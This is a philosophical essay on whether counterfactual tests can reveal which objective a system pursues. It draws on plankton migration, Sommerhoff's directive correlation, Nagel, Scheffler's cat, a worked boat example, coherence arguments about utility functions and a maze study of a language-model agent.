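# Can counterfactual tests show which objective a system pursues?

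## The idea that a system's goal is what it keeps steering toward

Biologists, psychologists, economists and engineers all explain behaviour by naming a goal. A salmon swims upstream to reach the water where it hatched, and a thermostat switches the boiler on to keep a room warm. Naming a goal goes beyond the record of what the system did, because several goals will normally fit the same record equally well. Philosophers call this underdetermination. One reply is that a system's real goal is whatever it would keep steering toward if its circumstances changed.

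The philosopher Larry Wright gave an illustration in 1973. Freshwater plankton change their depth during the day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. Since oxygen in the water normally varies with sunlight (or so Wright believed), this also keeps their oxygen supply roughly constant. Someone who only watched the lake could not tell which of the two was the goal. Wright's answer was to experiment with artificial light. If a lamp brightens the water before the oxygen level changes, plankton that hold light constant will sink, while plankton that hold oxygen constant will stay where they are. Wright took the goal to be constant light.

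Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, corrects the biology in this example. Light is the main cue for the daily movement, but the benefit to the animal is probably avoiding predators rather than maintaining a steady oxygen supply. Other research supports this account. According to *Animal behavior is central in shaping the realized diel light niche*, light is the dominant immediate cue, and the animals commonly stay below an isolume, a moving boundary at which light reaches a threshold. *High-resolution in situ imaging reveals size-specific moonlight responses in zooplankton* adds that plankton also escape harmful ultraviolet radiation by sinking, and cautions that much research oversimplifies by treating light as the only driver.

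The correction also matters for the test. A lamp can help distinguish a goal involving light from one involving oxygen, but not from one involving safety, since an animal under a lamp is both more brightly lit and easier to see. *Artificial light from sampling platforms changes zooplankton behavior*, a notice from the American ocean-research programme OCB, reports that lights on research ships disrupt the migration at night, which both the light and safety explanations predict. *Diel Vertical Migration in Deep Sea Plankton Is Finely Tuned* (van Haren and Compton, 2013) found that in the North Atlantic the migration followed local sunrise and sunset precisely between 500 and 650 metres down, and that it continued below that, where less than a ten-millionth of the near-surface light remains. A third explanation, that the animal keeps to a daily timetable of depths but departs from it when the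 light is wrong, would fit both the lamp and deep-sea findings.

An objective, or goal, is whatever someone takes a system to pursue. It may be a state of affairs, a variable such as the light level, or a reward function, which gives each state or transition a number whose sum over time the system supposedly maximises. A candidate objective is one that fits the behaviour so far. A perturbation is any change in the system's circumstances, including one that no experimenter makes, such as a passing cloud. An intervention is a perturbation that deliberately changes one variable, or how that variable depends on others, and leaves the rest of the causal set-up as it was. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) uses causal models in which an intervention replaces the rule that normally determines the variable with a constant. Wright's lamp is an intervention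 on light only if it does not also warm the water.

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose an action from what it observes, such as "sink when the light exceeds a certain level". An outcome has counterfactual robustness when the system would still bring it about under a stated range of perturbations, and that range is part of the claim. For example, plankton may stay in dim water under clouds, moonlight and lamps but fail to do so in a glass jar on a windowsill. Their failure in the jar would not show that dim water was never their goal.

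The idea predates this vocabulary. In Okasha's summary, Ernest Nagel named two marks of a goal-directed process in 1977. One is plasticity, the ability to reach the goal by different paths and from different starting points. The other is persistence, the ability to stay on course after a disturbance by compensating for it internally. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90 per cent.

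### The reply as an argument

To show that a system has one particular objective, and not merely that some guesses are wrong, the reply needs four premises:

1. Rival objectives that fit the same record recommend different behaviour in some other circumstance.
2. There is a fact about what the system would do in that circumstance.
3. What the system would do there shows its objective, and not an error or a breakdown.
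4. Once all such circumstances are counted, one objective remains.

The conclusion is that the system pursues the objective that remains. Precise versions of the reply depend on these premises to different degrees. They range from Sommerhoff's directive correlation of 1950, in which response and environment vary together so that a given result still follows, to the recent causal discovery of agents, which uses experiments on causal mechanisms to distinguish ends from means.

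It is easy to accept that there is a fact about what the system would do if a lamp were on, because someone can switch the lamp on. But most of the circumstances that the argument counts will never occur. If a machine runs a fixed program, the program determines what the machine would do, or with what probability, on any input. It is harder to say what would determine this for a person. Okasha observes that a person whose first attempt fails sometimes tries another means, sometimes changes goal and sometimes gives up. If an obstacle changes her goal, then what she would do after meeting it is a fact about her, but not obviously a fact about what she was pursuing before.

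The premise about error faces a similar difficulty. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a text drawing of a maze and told it to walk to a goal square. In some mazes a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the square every time. The experimenters then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went toward it. Where two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key in about 67 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues call the key a distractor, which treats these moves as lapses. The moves could also be signs of a second, weaker objective of collecting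 keys, and the move counts are consistent with both readings. Failure is also ambiguous, because a system that never reaches an outcome may not be pursuing it, or may be unable to get there, like Okasha's salmon whose home stream has dried up.

The argument needs its last premise, that some objective fits the system in every circumstance. If any two rival objectives diverge somewhere, then counting all circumstances leaves at most one, and possibly none. A system may steer by light in one kind of water and by food in another, so that no simple objective fits it throughout. We can always rescue the premise with a made-to-measure objective, in the extreme case "do in each circumstance exactly what this system does there", which fits any system. But if the system makes no mistakes, that objective also agrees with the correct one in every circumstance, so admitting it makes the premise that rivals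 always diverge somewhere false. The argument therefore needs a class of candidates wide enough that at least one fits and narrow enough that no two agree in every circumstance, and that class has to come from something other than the behaviour itself.

### What a test can return

After an experimenter has perturbed a system as often as time allows, one or more candidate objectives may still fit its behaviour. If several do, they may be behaviourally equivalent, meaning that they recommend the same behaviour in every possible circumstance, so no behavioural test can separate them. Or they may recommend different behaviour in circumstances that nobody has tried yet. The experimenter may not be able to tell these two cases apart, because in both the candidates agree on everything observed.

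Survivors that would diverge are a practical danger, because people usually want to know a system's objective in order to predict it somewhere new. Bellot and colleagues construct a case small enough to check by hand. A medical AI system chooses between two treatments so as to make the average outcome as high as possible, where each patient's outcome is 0 or 1 and blood pressure also affects it. They write down two different models of how treatment, blood pressure and outcome depend on one another. For each treatment, both models yield exactly the same statistics, and on those statistics treatment 1 is better. Doctors then consider using the system for patients who also take a second drug, one that fixes their blood pressure at the improved value. Working the two models through gives these average outcomes:

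| Patients and model | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A system that relied on the first model would keep prescribing treatment 1, while one that relied on the second would switch to treatment 0. More data on ordinary patients would not show which system the doctors had. These systems differ in their beliefs about the world and share the same objective, but systems with different objectives could present the same problem. They could agree throughout a record of any length and still behave differently under an intervention that the record leaves out.

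Researchers disagree about whether it is a problem if the remaining candidate goals all produce the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), who study how to infer an agent's reward function from its choices, think it is not. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they call this kind of ambiguity "representational". For example, one reward function might give four states rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, while another gives them 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each reward in the first list and dividing by 3 produces the second, and both lists have the same optimal behaviour in every environment. Amin and Singh regard them as two representations of the same incentives, since an agent should not care whether its reward comes in dollars or cents. They call ambiguity "experimental" when it arises because the experiments so far were insufficient.

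Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat ambiguity about a reward function as harmless or not depending on what the function is used for. Let *R\** be the true reward function and *R′* a learnt one. For any reward function *R*, let *f(R)* be the data it would produce and *g(R)* whatever one wants to compute from it. The ambiguity is harmless if *f(R′) = f(R\*)* always implies *g(R′) = g(R\*)*. Behaviourally equivalent objectives meet this condition by definition when the use is to predict optimal behaviour, but they may well not meet it when the use is to explain what goes on inside the system. Okasha thinks the most promising account of a goal is an inner state that represents an endpoint and helps to produce the behaviour. That account allows two systems to act alike in every circumstance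 yet pursue different things.

There is a similar dispute in the philosophy of language. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson considered how someone would interpret a wholly unfamiliar speaker, and argued that rival interpretations would always remain, with no objective criterion to decide between them. One could conclude that there was never any further fact to find, or that the interpreter was looking in the wrong place. Anyone left with equivalent objectives for a system faces the same choice.

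### Having a goal and having this one

All this assumes that the system has a goal. A marble released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom, and returns there after a push, yet few people would say that the bottom is its goal. Okasha lists failing to exclude the marble and failing to identify the plankton's goal as separate failures of behavioural definitions. The four premises bear only on which goal a system has and can hardly settle whether it has one. Amin and Singh point out that an agent that values every state equally may act in any way, so no series of experiments can rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything.

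Whether a system has a goal is easily confused with which goal it has. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, which is a claim about the first question, but part of their argument concerns the second. They describe a mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese, and ask whether its goal is this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They also ask whether it would run after a new piece that replaced the old one, and whether it would still go for the cheese if it could only eat it later. More generally, they ask how to distinguish a goal described by *n* conditions from a goal described by the same *n* conditions and one more, and they see no way to do it without precise definitions that would be impractical outside toy examples. But several of their questions about the mouse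 are about what it would do under some perturbation, and an experimenter could answer at least one of them by replacing the cheese. The list of rival goals has no obvious end, but this does not imply that tests cannot distinguish between two particular goals on it.

Okasha's doubt is more general. He writes that the goal of a process is "heavily underdetermined by the process's actual behavior". Hypothetical behaviour "may perhaps help", but experience with similar problems in philosophy persuades him that it is better to give up on behaviour and appeal directly to factors inside the system. His argument relies on how such problems have gone before and does not identify which premise fails, although the remedy depends on this. More perturbations are useless if rival objectives produce the same behaviour in every situation. But if the problem is distinguishing a system's errors from its aims,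 knowledge of its internals might repair the behavioural test without replacing it.

Arghal and colleagues argue that behavioural experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal if there is full observability, the agent maximises its utility optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and an observer can design those environments and watch the agent in them. They think agents built on language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

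## Directive correlation as a definition of steering

Exact behavioural definitions of purpose began to appear in the 1940s, and one of the earliest came out of work on anti-aircraft gunnery. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow spent part of the war trying to build a device that would predict from tracking data where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. They later wrote a general account of purpose with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) counts behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in this sense, but a clock is not, because it does not move toward a final condition,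 even though someone designed it for a purpose.

Rosenblueth and colleagues concede that "may be interpreted" is vague, and they make the definition more precise by adding negative feedback. Under negative feedback, the gap between the object and the goal controls what the object does next. Their example is a machine that chases a moving light. If the light moves left, the machine turns left, and it turns less as the gap closes. If it turns too far each time, its swings grow and it misses the light. They compare this with patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth.

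This account does not explain how to choose the goal. The error that controls the machine is the difference between its present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so an observer must choose a goal before measuring the error. For people, Rosenblueth and colleagues appeal to the awareness of voluntary activity. Someone who lifts a glass is aware of choosing to drink, and the muscles follow, but an observer has no comparable awareness to appeal to in the case of a torpedo.

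The feedback account also fits some purposeful behaviour badly. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for signals from its eyes to correct the strike. Rosenblueth and colleagues class the strike as purposeful but without feedback, although they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. They could reply that the snake had a signal from the frog before it struck, but then feedback would not be steering the strike. According to Okasha, the biologist Ernst Mayr later objected that feedback makes a goal-directed process more precise but is not what makes it goal-directed.

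The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite looked at the pattern of results instead of the mechanism. He called this pattern plasticity, and *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj, 2023) still builds on the version he published in 1947. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines a system as plastic with respect to an outcome if and only if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths. A falcon is plastic with respect to catching prey because it reaches the prey from wherever in the field it starts.

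Plasticity, so defined, applies only where there are actual successes. Tugby borrows Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat catches nothing, and its crouch is as consistent with waiting for a bird as with waiting for a mouse. The obvious fix, which Andrew Woodfield noted in 1976, is to say that the cat would have gone after a mouse if one had appeared. The definition also leaves out what makes the falcon's path suit the position of its prey, so ten catches by ten different paths could in principle all be luck.

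### Sommerhoff's definition

Sommerhoff (1950), in *Analytical biology*, had already offered a definition that speaks to both points. Directive correlation is a relation between a response and the environment that the response meets, and it holds with respect to some later result. It has five parts:

1. Some earlier state of affairs, the coenetic variable, affects both the response and the environment.
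2. The coenetic variable has a set of possible values, only one of which is actual. A different value would have meant a different response and a different environment.
3. Each value therefore gives a matched pair, made up of the response and the environment that go with it.
4. Every matched pair leads to the same later result, the focal condition.
5. No other pairing does. If the response that goes with one value met the environment that goes with another, the focal condition would not follow.

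Let the possible values be *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, and let *R*(*c*) and *E*(*c*) be the response and the environment that result from value *c*. The response is directively correlated with the environment, with respect to focal condition *G*, if *R*(*c*ᵢ) together with *E*(*c*ᵢ) produces *G* for every *i*, but *R*(*c*ᵢ) together with *E*(*c*ⱼ) does not produce *G* whenever *i* and *j* differ.

As a numerical example, suppose a house has a thermometer on its outside wall and none indoors. The house loses 0.2 kilowatts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. Cold takes some hours to pass through the walls, so the outdoor temperature in the evening determines how much heat the house loses overnight. It also determines how much heat the boiler supplies overnight, because the thermometer controls the boiler. The evening temperature is the coenetic variable, the boiler's output is the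 response, the heat loss belongs to the environment, and the focal condition is that the house settles at 20°C by morning. The last column gives the morning temperature if the boiler supplies 2 kilowatts regardless of the weather.

| Outdoor temperature in the evening | Heat loss of a house at 20°C | Matching boiler output | Morning temperature with the boiler at 2 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 4 kW | 4 kW | 10°C |
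| 5°C | 3 kW | 3 kW | 15°C |
| 10°C | 2 kW | 2 kW | 20°C |
| 15°C | 1 kW | 1 kW | 25°C |

These four evenings and four boiler outputs can be paired in sixteen ways, and only the four matched pairs give 20°C. For example, 1 kilowatt on the coldest evening leaves the house at 5°C, and 4 kilowatts on the mildest heats it to 35°C. So the boiler's output is directively correlated with the heat loss, with respect to the house being at 20°C.

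The boiler uses no feedback, since it gets no information about the temperature indoors. The snake's strike can also meet the definition without feedback, because the frog's position just beforehand affects both where the frog will be and where the snake aims. Including such cases is an advantage over the 1943 definition. However, the boiler's directive correlation holds for changes in the weather but not for changes in the windows. If someone leaves a window open, the house loses more heat while the outdoor thermometer reads the same as before, so the boiler does not compensate. A claim of directive correlation is therefore incomplete unless it names the coenetic variable and the set of its values. How wide that set should be is a further question.

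### More than a usual result

Directive correlation is already a counterfactual test, because it covers conditions that never occurred. Suppose that one winter the temperature is 10°C every evening. The house in the example will be at 20°C every morning, and so will a neighbouring house whose boiler has jammed at 2 kilowatts. A simpler definition, under which a system steers toward a result if the result usually happens, would count both houses as steering toward 20°C. Only the house with the working thermometer has directive correlation, because only that house would also be at 20°C the morning after an evening at 0°C, 5°C or 15°C.

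The fifth part adds a requirement that the other parts don't cover. A deep cellar might stay at 12°C in any weather, whatever the boiler does. That result is reliable, but mismatched pairs of weather and boiler output produce it just as well as matched ones. The boiler is not steering the cellar toward 12°C, because its output makes no difference.

To check the matched pairs, an experimenter changes the weather, or waits for it to change, and sees whether the house still reaches 20°C. To check the mismatched pairs, she holds the boiler at 2 kilowatts while the weather varies and sees whether the house now fails to reach 20°C. Without the second check, she could not distinguish the heated house from the cellar. This check is easy to leave out because a system that succeeds every time appears to have passed already.

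Directive correlation solves only part of the problem of Scheffler's cat. A mouse emerging to the left or to the right is a possible value of the coenetic variable even on a night when no mouse emerges, so the definition can still apply on that night. But every matched pair has to end in a catch. If the cat is too slow to catch any mouse, no pair does, and by this definition the cat is not steering toward a catch, however hard it runs. One could weaken the focal condition to "the cat gets closer to the mouse", but that changes the goal being tested. Tugby argues more generally that the most obvious counterfactual definitions of goal-directedness either face counterexamples or become vacuous. He compares them with failed attempts to define a disposition, such as fragility, by what a thing would do in various circumstances. He suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property of certain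 complex systems that no list of counterfactuals can replace.

### Nagel's version and the marble

Ernest Nagel's two marks of a goal-directed process, plasticity and persistence, overlap considerably with directive correlation. His plasticity is close to Braithwaite's. Persistence, the ability to compensate for disturbances, is also partly counterfactual, since Tugby explains a disturbance as something that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated. Bedau describes Nagel's example of blood in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When a mammal drinks or sweats, both rates change so that the blood's water concentration returns to its usual level.

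The marble in a bowl also has both marks, as does Bedau's example of a pendulum, which comes back to rest after a gust of wind. One could accept that such things have goals. Tugby, in *Teleology*, allows that the water cycle and the rock cycle might be goal-directed systems. Nagel did not go that far, because "goal-directed" would then apply to almost every process and would distinguish nothing.

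Nagel therefore added a requirement of independence, which he called orthogonality and which Okasha traces to Sommerhoff. The variables that govern a goal-directed process must be independent, meaning that, within certain limits, any value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others at that moment. The marble is supposed to fail this requirement. If it is three centimetres to the left of the centre, gravity and the slope push it to the right, and they could not push a marble at that point in the bowl to the left. In the blood, by contrast, no general law of nature prevents a high concentration of water from occurring together with slow kidneys. The way the body is organised normally prevents that combination.

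The requirement matters in Sommerhoff's definition because the fifth part is informative only if mismatched pairs are possible. For example, a boiler could supply 1 kilowatt on a freezing night, and the house would be cold. But if the marble's position fixes the force on it, there are no mismatched pairs, so it is trivially true that none leads to the bottom of the bowl.

Okasha nevertheless calls the requirement "somewhat obscure", and Bedau shows that which systems meet it depends on which variables have to be independent. If it is enough that two independent variables govern the system, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the air temperature changes the band's length and cannot be worked out from gravity. If there must instead be two independent restoring forces, meaning forces that bring the system back, the rubber pendulum fails, but a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet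 beneath it passes. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated as well excludes the magnet pendulum, but it also excludes the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the concentration of water and not to each other.

Another possibility is that the restoring forces must be independent of the forces that disturb the system. This would exclude almost everything that has a goal, since a system compensates successfully when its restoring forces match the disturbances. Nagel's later wording tries to avoid this by setting aside any balance that the system itself brings about. His example is the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. When the governor is disconnected, the engine can run fast or slowly whatever the position of the arms. Speed and position vary together only because the two are connected, so the balance comes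 from how the machine is built and not from the laws of nature alone.

Bedau replies that if someone shattered the bowl or sliced off its sides, pushing the marble would no longer produce a force that brings it back. The marble's return therefore also depends on how the system is put together, so the marble and bowl satisfy Nagel's revised condition. This seems right, because the curve of a bowl is as much a matter of construction as the linkage between a governor and an engine. To exclude the marble, Nagel would have to explain why the linkage counts as part of the system's organisation while the curve is merely part of the marble's circumstances, and he cannot get that distinction from the laws of nature. The same problem affects the fifth part of Sommerhoff's definition, since whether a mismatched pair is possible depends on what we hold fixed. No mismatched pair is possible if we hold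 the bowl fixed, but many are if the bowl could have been a dome.

### The goal has to come first

Even if the independence requirement could be repaired, Sommerhoff's definition would still relate a response and an environment to a focal condition that someone has already named. In the house example, that condition was 20°C from the start. If it is changed to 18°C, the same boiler fails on every row of the table. The definition can be used to test any given condition, and more than one may well pass, but it doesn't supply the conditions to test.

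Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics who reworked directive correlation using set theory and algebra, seems to have had this in mind. *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*, an index to his notebooks on ashby.info, lists a 1961 entry under "need for goal", with the summary that people often forget that planning must have a goal.

A faulty thermometer shows why it matters where the proposed goal comes from. Suppose the one on the outside wall reads three degrees too low. The boiler then supplies 0.6 kilowatts more than it should, and the house settles at 23°C on every row. The boiler passes the test for 23°C and fails it for 20°C. Bedau regards this kind of verdict as a mistake, because it implies that a defective system is directed to the wrong goal, when we want to say that it is failing to reach the right one. Other writers in this tradition would accept the verdict. Tugby notes that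 in 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener allowed that a weapon could be organised in a way that makes it kill innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions. 23°C is clearly the better answer for predicting tomorrow morning's temperature, but an engineer repairing the heating needs to know that the intended temperature is 20°C.

Some critics think an observer cannot supply the missing goal from outside. In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) argues that the 1943 account and its descendants fail because a goal must originate in an agent, and these accounts leave the agent out. If so, an observer cannot find the goal by trying one focal condition after another.

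A less drastic view is that the observer is needed only to find the goal. Bedau points out that undiscovered forms of life undoubtedly exist, and that they have goals that interest nobody. Directive correlation is compatible with this, since the boiler's output would be correlated with the weather, with respect to 20°C, even if no one had ever thought of that temperature. An observer could search more systematically by measuring everything in the house and testing each quantity in turn. But she would still have to decide what to measure, and she would never test for a goal involving a quantity she had left out.

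## Why several goals can fit the same steering

When an observer tests candidate goals one by one, several may pass, and in a small enough case she can count them. Suppose an unmanned boat crosses a lake with eight landing places, A to H, and sets its rudder according to the wind. Each candidate goal is a set of landing places, and the boat succeeds if it reaches any of them. One candidate contains only A, and another contains A and F. There are 2⁸ = 256 such sets, including the empty set, under which the boat can never succeed.

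In light winds the boat always ends at A or B. If it makes no mistakes, its goal includes both. Each of the other six landings may or may not belong to the goal, so 2⁶ = 64 possible goals fit this steering. In stronger winds the boat ends at C or D, so its goal includes those too, and 2⁴ = 16 possible goals remain.

One of those sixteen is the set of all eight landings. A boat with that goal would succeed wherever it went, so watching more successes cannot rule it out. Sommerhoff's definition can, because it also requires a response to miss the goal in conditions that call for a different response. The observer locks the rudder at its light-wind setting in a strong wind, then tries the other mismatches, and each time the boat ends up at E, F or G. None of these landings can belong to the goal, so only H remains undecided.

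| Evidence so far | Landings in the goal | Landings outside it | Undecided | Sets that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 8 | 256 |
| Light winds | A, B | none | 6 | 64 |
| Stronger winds as well | A, B, C, D | none | 4 | 16 |
| Mismatched rudder settings as well | A, B, C, D | E, F, G | 1 | 2 |

Counterfactual tests have removed all but two of the candidates. They would have removed those two as well if a mismatched crossing had ended at A, because the goal would then have had to both include and exclude A, which no set can do.

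The two remaining goals differ only in whether they include H, where the boat has never been. They would lead to different behaviour in a wind that put A, B, C and D out of reach but not H, because only a boat with the larger goal would have a reason to head there. Without such a wind, the observer's only evidence is that the boat has never chosen H. How strongly this counts against the larger goal depends on how the boat chooses among successful landings. If it picked at random from five equally good ones, it would avoid H on forty crossings in a row about once in 7,500 times. If it always goes to the nearest and H is always the farthest, she should expect never to see it there, even if it has the larger goal.

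The count also depends on the boat making no mistakes. If any one of its four usual landings might be a mistake, the goal has to include at least three of them, and ten sets fit instead of two.

The number of goals that fit the boat's steering also depends on how the observer divides the shore. Suppose each of the eight landings has an east and a west side, and the boat has always arrived on the east side, even with the rudder locked. There are now sixteen possible outcomes, of which the boat has reached four by its own steering and three by mismatched steering. Nine remain undecided, so the crossings that left two candidate goals now leave 2⁹ = 512. A coarser division can instead rule out every candidate. If the observer could not tell A from E, she would record the same landing as both a success and a miss, and would conclude that the boat had no goal. She can settle the west sides with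 more crossings, but she could then divide the outcomes again by time of arrival.

### Goals further along a causal chain

Suppose a bell rings in the harbour office whenever the boat reaches A, B, C or D, and only then. Landing at one of those four places and ringing the bell always happen on the same crossings, so they count as one candidate when candidates are sets of outcomes, even though they are different goals.

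Okasha considers a chain *b* → *g* → *c*, in which a behaviour brings about a goal that has a further consequence. He uses it to discuss Wright's suggestion that the biological function of a behaviour might be a consequence of its goal. If *c* helps an animal to survive and reproduce, so does *g*, because *g* causes *c*. A biologist could call either one the function, and the choice is partly a matter of convention about how to divide a long causal chain. Okasha adds in passing that the same is probably true of choosing which effect to call "the" goal.

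That step needs more argument than he gives it. Whatever causes something useful is itself useful to that extent, but someone who pursues an end does not pursue the means to it in the same way. Someone who takes a bitter medicine to get well will stop once she learns that it doesn't work, while someone who likes the taste will carry on. What each person would do in that case is a fact about her, not a convention. Which goal we attribute to a system seems to be purely a matter of convention only where nothing could break the link between means and end, or where the system would behave the same way if the link did break.

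Feeding shows how hard it can be to rule out that last possibility. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, point out that an animal cannot wait for nutrients to reach its tissues before it stops eating, because that commonly takes hours and it would badly overeat. Earlier signals, such as the stretching of the stomach, end the meal. Over one meal the animal therefore behaves as it would if a full stomach were its only goal. To test which goal it has, someone could bulk out its food with indigestible material for several weeks. If the animal learnt to eat more, or to look for other food, that would be evidence that it was pursuing nourishment. If it kept stopping at the same fullness and lost weight, it might have been pursuing fullness, or pursuing nourishment but unable to learn.

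A behaviour can also belong to several chains at once. In an example Tugby takes from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, a bird eats insects, which contributes to its own survival and arguably to the survival of its species, to the survival of its genes, and to the balance of the insect population. Tugby argues that the choice among these is not merely a matter of perspective, because each system's nature determines its goals. A perturbation can help distinguish what a behaviour contributes to from what it steers toward. If the bird ate just as many insects when they were scarce, its feeding would not be steering toward a balanced population, even if it happened to keep the population balanced in ordinary years.

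### An objective that fits any behaviour

The objective "produce exactly the behaviour I produce" fits any system under every perturbation. For the boat, this means setting the rudder in each wind just as this boat sets it. Sommerhoff's definition requires every mismatched crossing to miss the objective, but that does not rule this one out. If the boat uses a different setting for each wind, a rudder locked at the wrong setting is not where the boat would have set it, so the crossing misses the objective.

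The same objective can take the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible result according to how good it is. Let a history be a complete record of what the system observed and did, and let π be its policy. For simplicity, suppose that π never chooses at random. Define

*u*(*h*) = 1 if every action in history *h* is the one that π prescribes at that point, and *u*(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

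A system that follows π then always scores 1, whatever its environment, and a system that departs from π scores 0. The system's beliefs about its environment make no difference, because no belief could make departing from π worthwhile. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises the utility function that rewards those twitches.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this construction in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). Coherence arguments start from the claim that an agent whose choices don't fit expected utility maximisation will accept some series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. Some researchers had concluded that a very capable AI system would avoid such losses and would therefore have to pursue goals. Shah replied that every behaviour maximises some utility function over histories, so an agent could meet the condition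 without pursuing anything we would call a goal. Richard Ngo went further in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), arguing that the mathematics has substantial implications for real agents only after someone limits the preferences to what people consider relevant, whether those preferences are over states or over whole sequences of states.

Requiring that a goal concern outcomes and not the system's own actions can exclude the trivial objective, but whether it does again depends on how finely the observer divides the outcomes. Shah has a similar intuition that human well-being is a goal but "pick actions that start with the letter A" is not, although he could not say in theory what distinguishes them. The requirement works for the boat if the outcomes are the eight landings, because none of them is defined by rudder settings. But if the boat keeps a log of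 its rudder settings, arriving with exactly those settings in the log is also an outcome, and pursuing that outcome amounts to pursuing the trivial objective.

It also excludes some real goals. Hill and colleagues describe how a young male zebra finch learns to sing by imitating its father. The bird practises thousands of times, and certain dopamine neurons in its brain become more active as its song gets closer to the father's. Its goal concerns its own output, but the bird can miss this goal, unlike the trivial objective, and at first it usually does. It might be better, then, to require that a system could fail to meet its goal. That would exclude the trivial objective, but an observer would have to know which attempts were failures. Researchers could judge the finch's attempts using the father's song and recordings from the brain, but they could not have done so from the young bird's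 singing alone.

A different reply is that a goal must be simpler than the policy it explains. "Win the game" is far shorter than a list of the move a chess program would make in every position, whereas the trivial objective contains the whole list and so is no shorter. Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg applied a version of this idea in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They used probability theory, with a preference for simple explanations, to compare how well a goal and a mechanical rule explained a path through a toy environment. Their method classified a system that went straight to a particular zone as an agent and one that ran in circles as a device.

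An observer can even use simplicity to choose between the boat's two remaining goals. If A, B, C, D and H have jetties while E, F and G are bare beaches, "any jetty" is simpler than "any jetty except H". "Any jetty" is a reasonable guess, and it predicts that the boat would use H if it had to, but none of the crossings supports it. The choice also depends on vocabulary, since an observer whose map had one name for A, B, C and D would find "any jetty except H" simpler.

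Requiring simplicity gives a stranger result for the *Portia* spiders that Okasha describes. They hunt by taking long detours, during which they lose sight of their prey. Experiments show that they do not plan these routes in advance, though they seem to. At each moment the spider chooses its direction by a rule of thumb about whether there are horizontal lines in view. "Reach the prey" is also short, but it predicts the route only when combined with a map of the surroundings and an account of how the spider would plan. If these count toward its length, the rule of thumb is probably simpler, and the simplicity requirement implies that the spider is not pursuing its prey. Okasha would agree that the spider has no beliefs or desires about the route, but it seems odd to say it has no goal when it reliably reaches its prey by such different routes.

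### Taylor and the first cyberneticians

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) objected that several terms in the 1943 behavioural definition of purpose by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow were too broad. Their account of behaviour implies that a still object is behaving if the things around it are moving. They also relied on a "correlation" between an object and its goal without defining the word, so Taylor took it to mean only that the two stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, a rock on a river bed would be correlated with every leaf that settled beside it. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

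*Philosophy of Science* published Taylor's criticism, a reply and his rejoinder in a single issue in 1950. In the reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener said that Taylor objected to almost everything in the original paper and complained that he offered no account of his own. They still held that an observer can recognise purpose from behaviour. Taylor conceded the omission and proposed an account based on belief and desire. He used "belief" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses under him counts as having believed it would hold him, even if the thought never crossed his mind.

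Sommerhoff's definition, which appeared in the same year, excludes the rock, because the rock does nothing different for different leaves and so has no responses to mismatch. Taylor's doubt about human purposes is harder to answer. An observer of the boat has to decide what the possible outcomes are before she can count anything, and she will probably choose the ones that matter to people. The result is still not subjective, because once she has chosen the eight landings, the crossings determine which sets remain. Taylor's own proposal has a similar difficulty, because a desire produces behaviour only in combination with beliefs, and many combinations of the two could have sent the same man to the same chair.

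### The cat and the missing mouse

Israel Scheffler raised two further problems in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) and returned to the subject in a 1963 book. The problems were that the same behaviour can fit many goals and that the object of a goal may not exist. Both arise in his example of a cat at an empty mousehole.

Adding that the cat would have gone after a mouse if one had appeared does not solve the first problem. As Tugby reports, Scheffler pointed out that the cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream. If what the cat would have done determines its goal, then its crouching seems to be directed at cream as much as at mice.

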